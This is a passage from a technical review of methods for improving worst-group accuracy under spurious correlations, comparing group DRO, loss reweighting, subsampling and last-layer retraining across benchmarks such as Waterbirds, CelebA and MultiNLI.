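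Suppose there are ten cats for every dog. With equal weights, the cats together have ten times as much influence on the classifier as the dogs. To balance this, each dog needs a coefficient ten times as large as each cat's, and therefore a weight of 10³ = 1,000. For other values of α, the weight is τ^(α + 2).

Wang and colleagues proved that such weights work for two classes whose examples form clusters around centres at right angles, with far more features than examples. With weights between τ³/2 and 2τ³, the test error on balanced data is at most

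exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/(τd))

where c is a constant, n is the number of training examples, ‖μ‖ is the distance of each centre from the origin and d is the number of features. If n, d, ‖μ‖ and τ grow at suitable rates, this error goes to zero while the max-margin classifier's error stays at or above 1/8. The theorem concerns imbalanced classes, though, and contains no spurious attribute.

### Tests on networks that fit their data

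Wang and colleagues then trained networks without regularisation, continuing after they reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset was a 2% sample of CelebA, whose four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. The other was drawn from CIFAR-10 and had ten times as many cats as dogs. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets over ten runs.

| Dataset | Weights | Cross-entropy | Polynomial loss |
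|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (2%) | None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| | Inverse frequency | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| | Inverse frequency, squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| | Inverse frequency | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| | Inverse frequency, to the power 1.5 | 57.4% | 63.0% |

As the theory predicts, larger weights helped under the polynomial loss but not under cross-entropy. However, the gains over unweighted cross-entropy were only about 3 points. Wang and colleagues also raised the weights to powers below the theoretical 3, using the largest that still allowed stable training. In the CelebA sample, the largest group is 44 times as large as the smallest, so cubed weights would differ by a factor of about 84,000.

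Early stopping did at least as well as the polynomial loss on CelebA. Cross-entropy with inverse-frequency weights reached 84.9% when Wang and colleagues stopped training at the best validation accuracy, while the polynomial loss reached 82.7% in a network that had fitted its training data. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost equal, at 62.5% with early stopping and 63.0% with the polynomial loss.

The loss made a larger difference in combination with group DRO. Wang and colleagues compared it with the vector-scaling loss, which demands larger margins for smaller groups. These are the worst-group accuracies on the CelebA sample, again for networks that fitted all their training data:

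| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1% | 60.4% |
| Vector-scaling | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| Polynomial, weighted when used without group DRO | 53.3% | 66.5% |

With group DRO, the polynomial loss beat the vector-scaling loss by 8 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, and cross-entropy by 6 points, about twice the standard error. The polynomial loss probably helps because it stays well above zero after the network has fitted the data, so differences between groups continue to change the group weights. The proof covers only fixed weights, so it does not establish this explanation.

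In Wang and colleagues' experiment, group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points even with cross-entropy, although it had gained nothing on the full CelebA dataset in 2019. They tuned the step size for the group weights and used far fewer images, so the two experiments differ in more than one way.

### Larger margins for smaller groups

In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues keep the exponential tail but change what counts as a large enough z. Apart from an optional weight, their vector-scaling loss is

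log(1 + exp(ι − Δz))

where each class or group has its own additive constant ι and multiplier Δ. Once z is large, this is close to exp(ι − Δz). The constant ι acts like a weight of exp(ι), so its effect disappears as z grows. The effect of Δ grows in proportion to z and therefore persists.

If minority examples have Δ = 0.5 and majority examples have Δ = 1, a minority example at z = 20 has the same loss as a majority example at z = 10. As training lowers the largest remaining losses, it pushes the nearest minority examples twice as far from the decision boundary as the nearest majority examples.

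For separable data and a linear classifier, Kini and colleagues proved that if one minimises the loss over parameters of length at most R, the direction of the solution converges, as R grows, to that of the classifier that solves

minimise ‖θ‖, subject to z ≥ δ for minority examples and z ≥ 1 for majority examples

Here δ is the majority multiplier divided by the minority one. The problem contains no weights or additive constants. In the example with points at −1 and +1, using a multiplier of 0.5 for the positive point and 1 for the negative point moves the final boundary from 0 to −1/3.

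A minority multiplier below 1 reduces the influence of minority examples at the start of training. When all parameters are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to its multiplier Δ, so a multiplier of 0.5 halves the gradient. Additive constants can compensate for this.

Kini and colleagues observed both effects on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of very different sizes. After 200 epochs, a network trained with multipliers alone had a training accuracy of about 93%, compared with 97% for one trained with additive constants as well. After 300 epochs, the two had almost the same accuracy on balanced test data. The constants sped up training, but the multipliers largely determined the final test accuracy.

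Multipliers can also cause problems if the network still misclassifies minority examples. At z = −5, the loss is about 5.0 with Δ = 1 but only 1.7 with Δ = 0.3, so the multiplier that increases the margin required of correctly classified examples also reduces the penalty for mistakes. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) warns that multipliers may do harm for this reason when the imbalance is extreme.

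On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set each group's multiplier to the ratio of its size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. Waterbirds on land get a multiplier of 0.29, so their target margin is about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land. They trained ResNet50 for 300 epochs and did not tune the power. The table gives worst-group accuracy at the last epoch, averaged over ten runs.

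| Change to cross-entropy | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive constants | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multipliers | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

Multipliers helped with or without group DRO, and additive constants alone did little. The best result, 79.9%, was still below the 84.6% that group DRO achieved with a strong l2 penalty and the 86.0% it achieved with early stopping.

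In the first row, the average for group DRO is close to the 76.9% from the 2019 experiment, but the average for ordinary training is well above the earlier 60.0%. Group DRO therefore seems to beat ordinary training on Waterbirds after the network has fitted its data, but by about 7 points instead of 17.

Multipliers have a less clear advantage in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, multipliers alone gave 60.2%, no better than unweighted cross-entropy, while additive constants alone gave 66.9%, the opposite of the order the theorem predicts. All the networks had fitted their training data, but they may need far more training to approach the limit that the theorem describes. The effect of additive constants should fade as slowly as that of weights. The best multipliers were also at the edge of the range tested, so stronger ones might have done better.

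Using both adjustments gave 69.3% accuracy, the highest of any method in that comparison. The same loss gave 58.6% when Wang and colleagues searched only around the settings recommended in the original work. A method that avoids tuning an l2 penalty may therefore need just as much tuning elsewhere.

### Discarding most of the data

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study of model size. Subsampling leaves 3.4% of the training images on CelebA (about 5,500) and 4.6% on Waterbirds.

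A large network trained on the subsampled CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the images with importance weights had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average.

Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but only subsampling changes how much a network has to memorise. In the linear example with 10,000 training images, 100 of them in the minority groups, the squared parameter length was about 400 for a classifier that relied on the spurious feature and 4,600 for one that relied on the core feature, and reweighting changes neither total.

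Subsampling reduces the majority from 9,900 images to 100. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature must still memorise the same 100 minority images, so its total stays at about 400. The core feature now misclassifies far fewer images, so the total for a classifier that relies on it falls to about 90, and training therefore favours the core feature.

### A second explanation for subsampling

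*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation that does not involve memorisation. The max-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class, and these are usually more extreme in a larger sample.

If a single feature is normally distributed in each class with a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme of 10,000 majority examples in the direction of the other class lies on average about 3.85 from its class centre. The most extreme of 100 minority examples lies about 2.5 from its own. If the classes are far enough apart to be separable, the boundary lies halfway between these two examples, about 0.7 closer to the minority centre than the midpoint between the class centres. Discarding 9,900 majority examples removes this shift on average. Weighting the examples doesn't move the outermost ones, so it doesn't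 change the boundary.

If the feature is uniformly distributed, it has a fixed maximum, and the largest value in each sample comes close to it. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that in this case subsampling has no systematic advantage over keeping all the data and can do worse.

Imbalanced groups change the direction of the boundary rather than its position. When the majority groups spread out far enough, the minority examples no longer constrain the boundary. The classifier then converges to the one that would be ideal without the minority groups, and that classifier uses the spurious feature. The theorem requires the outermost majority examples to extend further than the outermost minority ones by at least twice the distance that the spurious attribute shifts the data. With the sample sizes above, this condition holds only if the shift is at most about 0.7 standard deviations.

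Sagawa and colleagues analysed nearly the opposite case, where the spurious feature is so precise that its shift is at least 16 standard deviations. The two theories therefore apply to different data, and subsampling could help for either reason.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also took a ResNet50 trained on each image dataset, kept its features fixed, and retrained the last layer on a balanced subsample. This raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced the 2,048 features to the four combinations that explained about 99% of the variance. The leading combination did not look uniformly distributed within groups, which fits their theory. This is weak evidence, though, because many other distributions are also non-uniform.

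Subsampling discards training data. On the 2% sample of CelebA, where the smallest group has 33 images, it leaves only 132 images for training. Wang and colleagues found that training on these gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, higher than any of the modified losses, but with a standard error of 8.6 points over ten runs. The result depended heavily on the random seed and on which images the subsample kept.

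### Is the problem only in the last layer?

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argue that ordinary training can produce good features even when the network does badly on rare groups, and that the bias may be confined to the last layer.

Menon and colleagues looked at the features and found that examples from the same group clustered together reasonably well, so the features still distinguished the groups. They also found that the network's output scores differed between groups by a consistent shift. This suggested two corrections that leave the earlier layers unchanged:

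- Retrain the last layer on the fixed features, for instance after subsampling the larger groups.
- Keep the whole network, but use a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious attribute.

Both corrections were competitive with methods that change how the whole network is trained, and after correction larger models could have a lower worst-group error. The paper limits its claim to "certain settings". Unlike group DRO, separate thresholds require knowing the spurious attribute of each new example, such as the background of a photograph.

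This account is compatible with memorisation's role in the failure. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment on model size, training changed only the classifier on top of fixed features, so all the harm from a larger model came from that classifier.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the features more directly. They trained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

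| Training images with matching backgrounds | Worst group, original test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained without any birds on the wrong background misclassified most of the worst group, but it recognised about 94% of birds of the same kind when the background was removed. It had learned as much about the birds as a network trained on balanced data, but the backgrounds overrode this information.

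ResNet50 had already learned about objects in pretraining, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from random parameters. Each image had a simple spurious picture in the top half and a harder core picture in the bottom half. When the two always matched in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Even then, a new last layer trained on balanced data could recover the core picture in every combination of pictures except the hardest, which paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. When the pictures matched in 99% of the images or fewer, the new layer recovered the core picture with high accuracy in every combination.

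### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take a balanced subset of held-out data, keeping the whole of the smallest group and equally many examples from each other group.
4. Train a new last layer on this subset by logistic regression.

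Kirichenko and colleagues repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each subset has only 532 images, compared with 2,048 features. The new layer could easily fit them all, so they add an l1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to zero. DFR thus avoids strong regularisation of the network, but not of its last layer. The last layer's regularisation is easier to tune because the problem is convex, training takes minutes and there is only one setting.

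| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched tuned group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it was 3 points behind. It needs group labels only for the held-out data, whereas group DRO needs them for the whole training set. But DFR trains on validation images that the other methods mostly use only for tuning. On Waterbirds, these include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labelled data should use it to improve the model.

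Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works considerably better on held-out data than on the original training images, which Menon and colleagues had used. This is probably because the earlier layers have already adapted to the training images. If the network has memorised an image of a waterbird on land, its features make that image easy to classify, so a new last layer learns little from it about unseen birds. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) likewise uses separate parts of the data to train the network and to retrain its last layer.

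### Why retraining works

Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that ordinary training compresses the features of each class towards a single point, dominated by the majority group. Held-out examples would not be compressed, so retraining on them might lead to a fairer max-margin classifier.

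The experiments did not support this. The compression did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs on any of four datasets. The retrained layer also approached the max-margin classifier extremely slowly, and the size of its margin was a poor predictor of accuracy on each group.

Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. Hill and colleagues reinterpreted two methods that work without fully balanced groups. One balances only the classes, which partly balances the groups. The other gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label, and adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1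 has about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Many of the low-probability examples belong to minority groups, so this weighting balances the groups without using group labels.

If balance is what matters, last-layer retraining is largely subsampling or reweighting applied to a small problem. It is still useful because the features can come from all the training data, and only the last layer depends on the small balanced set.

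One recent method instead rescales the features and needs no group labels. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege and colleagues show that a max-margin last layer favours high-variance features, because these need smaller weights to achieve the same margin. An l2 penalty also favours them. Whitening removes this advantage by making the features uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1.

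Holstege and colleagues analysed a version of the example from Bayat and colleagues, in which the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature. When there are more noise features than examples, their theorem puts the core feature's influence on the prediction after whitening at about 0.97, compared with 0.02 for the spurious feature. But whitening also enlarges the noise features. These add a random error of about 0.1 to the prediction when there are twice as many noise features as examples, and about 1, as large as the signal, when there are only 1% more noise features than examples. Holstege and colleagues reduced this problem with a more stable estimate of the features' variances and correlations. They also reported that whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks and could improve DFR.

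### Where the last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. *Freeze then Train* (2022) compared features before and after ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA, while adding increasing amounts of noise to the core feature. The benefit of training shrank as the noise grew. On Waterbirds with a lot of noise, ordinary training made the features worse, and a new last layer did better on the features from before training.

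Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data. They found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but that the resulting models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Worst-group accuracy measures performance on predefined groups, so a model can improve on it and still use the spurious feature.

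*BiasFlow* (2026) makes a related distinction between the robustness of one chosen last layer and the behaviour of new last layers on the same features. DFR addresses only the first. The features still contain information about the background, so a last layer later trained on imbalanced data could rely on it again.

The balanced data must also have accurate labels, because a few wrong ones can matter a lot when a group has only 133 examples. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) note that many last-layer methods are susceptible to label noise, and propose a correction.

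An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, suggests how much retraining the last layer can change a network's behaviour. They used images whose shape suggests one object and whose surface texture suggests another, and measured how often a network's choice followed the shape. An ordinary ResNet50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

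## Does regularised group DRO beat simpler methods?

Regularised group DRO usually beats ordinary training, although better tuning of ordinary training has closed much of the gap. Group DRO has only a small advantage over methods that balance the groups, except on MultiNLI, where it was at least 8 points ahead in two separate comparisons.

### Can fixed weights do the same job?

Importance weighting keeps the group weights fixed, while group DRO changes them during training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights can do just as well if the loss is continuous and convex and the set of allowed parameters is closed, bounded and convex. Under these conditions, any model that minimises the worst-group loss also minimises the weighted loss for some choice of weights.

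The proof treats training as a game in which one player chooses the parameters θ to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the weights q to raise it. With a convex loss, the order of moves doesn't matter, so the game has an equilibrium (θ*, q*) in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. This means θ* minimises the loss weighted by q*.

These weights need not be the inverse group frequencies that importance weighting normally uses. Suppose a model must output the same number c for every example. The right answer is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and noisy labels add 0.3 to the second group's squared error whatever c is. The group losses are then

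L₁ = c² and L₂ = (c − 1)² + 0.3

Equal weights give c = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.55. Group DRO gives c = 0.65, where both losses are about 0.42. Fixed weights of 0.35 and 0.65 would give the same answer, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

The theorem also implies little about models that can fit every example. Every perfect fit minimises the weighted loss for any weights, so the weights do not determine which one training will produce.

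If the loss is not convex, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted loss also minimises the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Suppose one parameter setting has losses of 0 and 1 on two data points, another has losses of 1 and 0, and a compromise has a loss of 0.6 on both. With weights w and 1 − w on the points, the weighted losses of the three settings are 1 − w, w and 0.6. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so one of the first two settings has a lower weighted loss than the compromise, whatever the weights. If the loss were convex, the setting halfway between the first two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points.

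The counterexample proves that fixed weights can fail, but not that they do fail for networks such as ResNet50 and BERT. That takes experiments.

### The tuned comparison of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, importance weighting and group DRO, choosing the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. For importance weighting, they drew examples from every group equally often. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the sampling error in brackets.

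| Dataset | ERM | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the image datasets, importance weighting achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO still led by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about twice the sampling error of the difference. On CelebA it led by 5.6 points (ten photographs), about one and a half times the sampling error. These sampling errors do not include variation between training runs.

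Sagawa and colleagues also tried more settings for group DRO than for the other two methods. On each image dataset, they tried the same three l2 penalties for all three methods. For group DRO, they also tried five non-zero group adjustments at one of these penalties, making eight settings in total.

This probably mattered on Waterbirds. Without an adjustment, group DRO reached 84.6% with a strong l2 penalty and 86.0% after one epoch, both below the 88.0% for importance weighting. Those two results came from runs without best-epoch selection, so they do not prove that the adjustment produced group DRO's lead. On CelebA, however, group DRO reached 88.3% after one epoch without an adjustment.

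The result is much clearer on MultiNLI, where group DRO beat importance weighting by 12.9 points, about six times the sampling error. Importance weighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal weighting put too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. They note that some groups may be easier to fit than others, so equal weights may not produce equal losses.

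Group DRO and importance weighting both need group labels for training, and the quality of these labels may matter as much as the choice of method. In the CelebA test with 64 imperfect groups, group DRO reached 78.9%, below the 83.3% that importance weighting reached with the four correct groups. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments differed in tuning.

Irrelevant attributes do limited harm to the objective. They split each group into subgroups, and a group's average loss can never exceed the highest loss among its subgroups, so a low maximum over the subgroups still guarantees a low loss for the whole group. However, the subgroups are small. Four irrelevant yes-or-no attributes divide the 1,387 blond men in the training set into 16 subgroups with an average of 87 images each. Replacing gender with lipstick removes the guarantee, because the new groups no longer fit inside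 the original ones.

### How much of the lead was tuning?

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports a much larger search. For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They chose the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

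| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group reweighting is the same as importance weighting. Class reweighting balances only the class labels, so it needs no group labels for training. Group DRO has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly below subsampling's 82.2%. In a statistical test, the three methods that use group labels for training differed significantly only on MultiNLI.

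ERM has improved the most since 2019. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 79.7% on CelebA, while group DRO's fell slightly on both.

| Dataset | Group DRO's lead over ERM, 2019 | Group DRO's lead over ERM, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.7 points | 1.6 points |
| CelebA | 41.1 points | 7.2 points |
| MultiNLI | 11.3 points | 10.4 points |

If the two studies differ only in tuning, then tuning accounts for about 94% of the original lead on Waterbirds, 82% on CelebA and 8% on MultiNLI. There may be other differences, but Idrissi and colleagues say their code closely follows the earlier implementation, so tuning is the most likely explanation.

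The 2019 search was narrow, because Sagawa and colleagues trained the image networks with batches of 128 and used one learning rate for each penalty. In the later search, the best ERM setting for Waterbirds used batches of four. The best setting for CelebA used batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.1, much like the strong-penalty run in which ERM had scored 37.8%. The main difference was a learning rate ten times as high. A strong penalty therefore does not always make ERM's worst-group accuracy poor, though the 2019 results alone might suggest it does.

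However, the later ERM figures are not typical of ordinary use. People who train with ERM usually select the model with the best average accuracy, whereas Idrissi and colleagues selected the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Other researchers have since reported much lower ERM figures, such as 46.9% on CelebA in the original study of deep feature reweighting.

Group DRO was not especially difficult to tune. On CelebA, its five best settings were within 0.8 points of one another, compared with 5.4 points for ERM. But it took a median of 39 minutes per epoch, compared with 5 for subsampling.

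### Why MultiNLI is different

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does well on MultiNLI because the spurious attribute matters in only a small part of the data. Only about 7% of the training pairs have one of the negation words in the second sentence, so a model must learn other features for good average accuracy. But nearly every Waterbirds image has a background that helps predict the label.

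Balancing the groups completely removes the correlation between negation and contradiction. Subsampling does this by keeping 1,521 pairs from each of the six groups, 9,126 in total, which discards about 96% of the training data. Reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect. Group DRO can increase the weight on the difficult groups without making all the weights equal.

Idrissi and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and support it only with one hand-picked pair of sentences that group DRO classified correctly and the balancing methods did not. Differences in difficulty between the groups could also explain the advantage, and both explanations could be true. The advantage has appeared in two separate implementations. Deep feature reweighting came closer to group DRO than importance weighting or subsampling did, finishing about 3 points behind.

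### Without strong regularisation or labelled validation data

Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much each method loses under less favourable conditions. In one test, they selected models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. In another, they still selected by worst-group accuracy but allowed only a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. Subtracting the reported losses from the best results gives these averages over the four datasets:

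| Method | Best result | Selected by average accuracy | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

With weak regularisation, subsampling lost only 1.5 points and finished about 7 points ahead of group DRO. This is consistent with the theory that reweighting loses its effect once a network fits its data, while subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit. Group DRO still helped without strong regularisation, beating ERM by about 6 points.

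Group DRO's score fell 14.9 points, to 65.6%, when models were selected by average accuracy. ERM scored 73.5% with group labels in the validation set. In this comparison, group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one. Using them only to choose a model also requires far fewer labels, because a validation set is usually much smaller than a training set.

Few people would face exactly this choice, because anyone with group labels for the whole training set could hold out some of those examples for validation. But the smallest group might then have only a handful of validation images.

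Most published comparisons also rely on labelled validation data to tune every method, so they show what each method can achieve when someone can measure worst-group accuracy reliably. Without that measurement, subsampling had the best average of the methods in the table.

### Domains that the model has never seen

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups. Some researchers have tested it on a harder problem, domain generalisation, in which the test data come from a source that was absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for this problem with seven image datasets, each divided into domains. In one dataset the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles, and in another they are different styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches.

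Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They compared nine methods, including ERM and group DRO, for which each training domain was a group. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and hidden domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

They found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. On the dataset of picture styles, for example, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Some of this improvement came not from ERM itself but from choices such as data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work had used, though those choices were also available to the competing methods.

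A later table in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) compares group DRO with ERM on five of the datasets. ERM averaged 63.3% accuracy and group DRO about 61%. Group DRO was less accurate on all five, but by only about one point or less on three. The largest difference was on DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9% and group DRO 33.3%. One possible reason is that a hard-to-learn domain keeps a high loss and so takes weight away from the others, though the table does not test this.

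These results are consistent with the findings on Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO minimises the worst loss over mixtures of the training groups, and a new domain is generally not such a mixture. A low loss on photographs and cartoons therefore does not guarantee a low loss on sketches. The table also reports average accuracy over the hidden domains, which group DRO does not optimise.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because the rule depends on assumptions about the test data. The argument also applies to group DRO, because much of its success depends on validation data with group labels.

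The WILDS benchmark, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, also tests robust methods on naturally occurring shifts between training and use. Delzer and Bender cite WILDS and DomainBed among benchmarks that often gave mixed results, with ERM sometimes matching or beating newer methods.

### A reproducibility study with very little data

Delzer and Bender's own comparison, published in April 2026, is a severe test of group DRO. Most of their training sets have 800 images, with only eight in each minority group, and the validation sets have only two per minority group. They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters with ERM, then applied each correction method to the resulting network.

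They used five classification tasks. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. The other four tasks are detecting smiles, where the spurious attribute is a watermark; classifying hair colour, where it is gender; detecting cancer in tissue samples, where it is which of two hospitals the sample came from; and classifying the maturity of ovarian follicles, where it is their size. Most tasks have a symmetric version with two minority groups and an asymmetric version with one.

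The table gives each method's worst-group test accuracy. Methods that need group labels were trained with correct ones. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a balanced subset. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images to change the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that an image's true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

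| Dataset | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
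| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Averaged over the nine datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 22% to 36% with DFR, 48% with group DRO and 63% with CFKD. Group DRO therefore beat DFR, the simplest method here, but not CFKD, which is much more elaborate. CFKD also had an advantage the others lacked, because Delzer and Bender gave it a teacher network trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert.

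The set-up puts both group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Most of the original networks had already fitted every training image, so their losses were close to zero before the correction began. Delzer and Bender suggest that this left both methods with only tiny updates to make. They regularised group DRO with weight decays from 0.01 to 1, of which 0.1 usually worked best. But regularising a network after it has memorised its data may not have the same effect as regularising it from the start.

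DFR was also at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender had so few images that they reused training images instead of the held-out data its designers recommend. On all but the follicles, DFR had only 32 images, most of which the network already classified correctly. On the follicles, it had 93 images per group, many of them still misclassified, and it did better than group DRO.

The tiny validation sets make individual results unreliable. With two images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network with 50% accuracy on that group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. On the symmetric smiling task, group DRO scored 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic method. Only 20% of the labels that method gave for one minority group were correct. Better labels cannot have caused the lower score, so chance in training or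 model selection probably did.

### When the groups leave out the label

A benchmark from May appears to show no benefit from group DRO. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on text from two sources, such as clinical notes from two institutions. A positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and they reversed this at test time. They tried 16 random settings for each method and ran each method's best setting with five seeds.

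Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% for both ERM and group DRO, 64% for upsampling (repeating examples from the smaller groups) and 65% for subsampling. Group DRO was within one point of ERM on every dataset.

The choice of groups can explain this. Tan and colleagues defined group DRO's groups by source alone, whereas the sampling methods balanced the combinations of source and label. In their experiment, 80% of the examples from one source were positive, compared with 20% from the other. A classifier that predicts the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time in both groups. Group DRO would have no difference between the groups to correct, so it would behave much like ERM. But the same classifier would always be wrong on negative examples from the first source and positive examples from the second.

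With four groups, one for each combination of source and label, that classifier would misclassify every example in two of them, and group DRO would increase the weights of those two groups. The benchmark therefore shows that group DRO fails when the groups hide the spurious correlation. It does not show that balancing is better when both methods use the same groups. Regularisation was also fairly weak, with a weight decay of at most 0.01, although training used early stopping.

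### Does the training loss vanish in language models?

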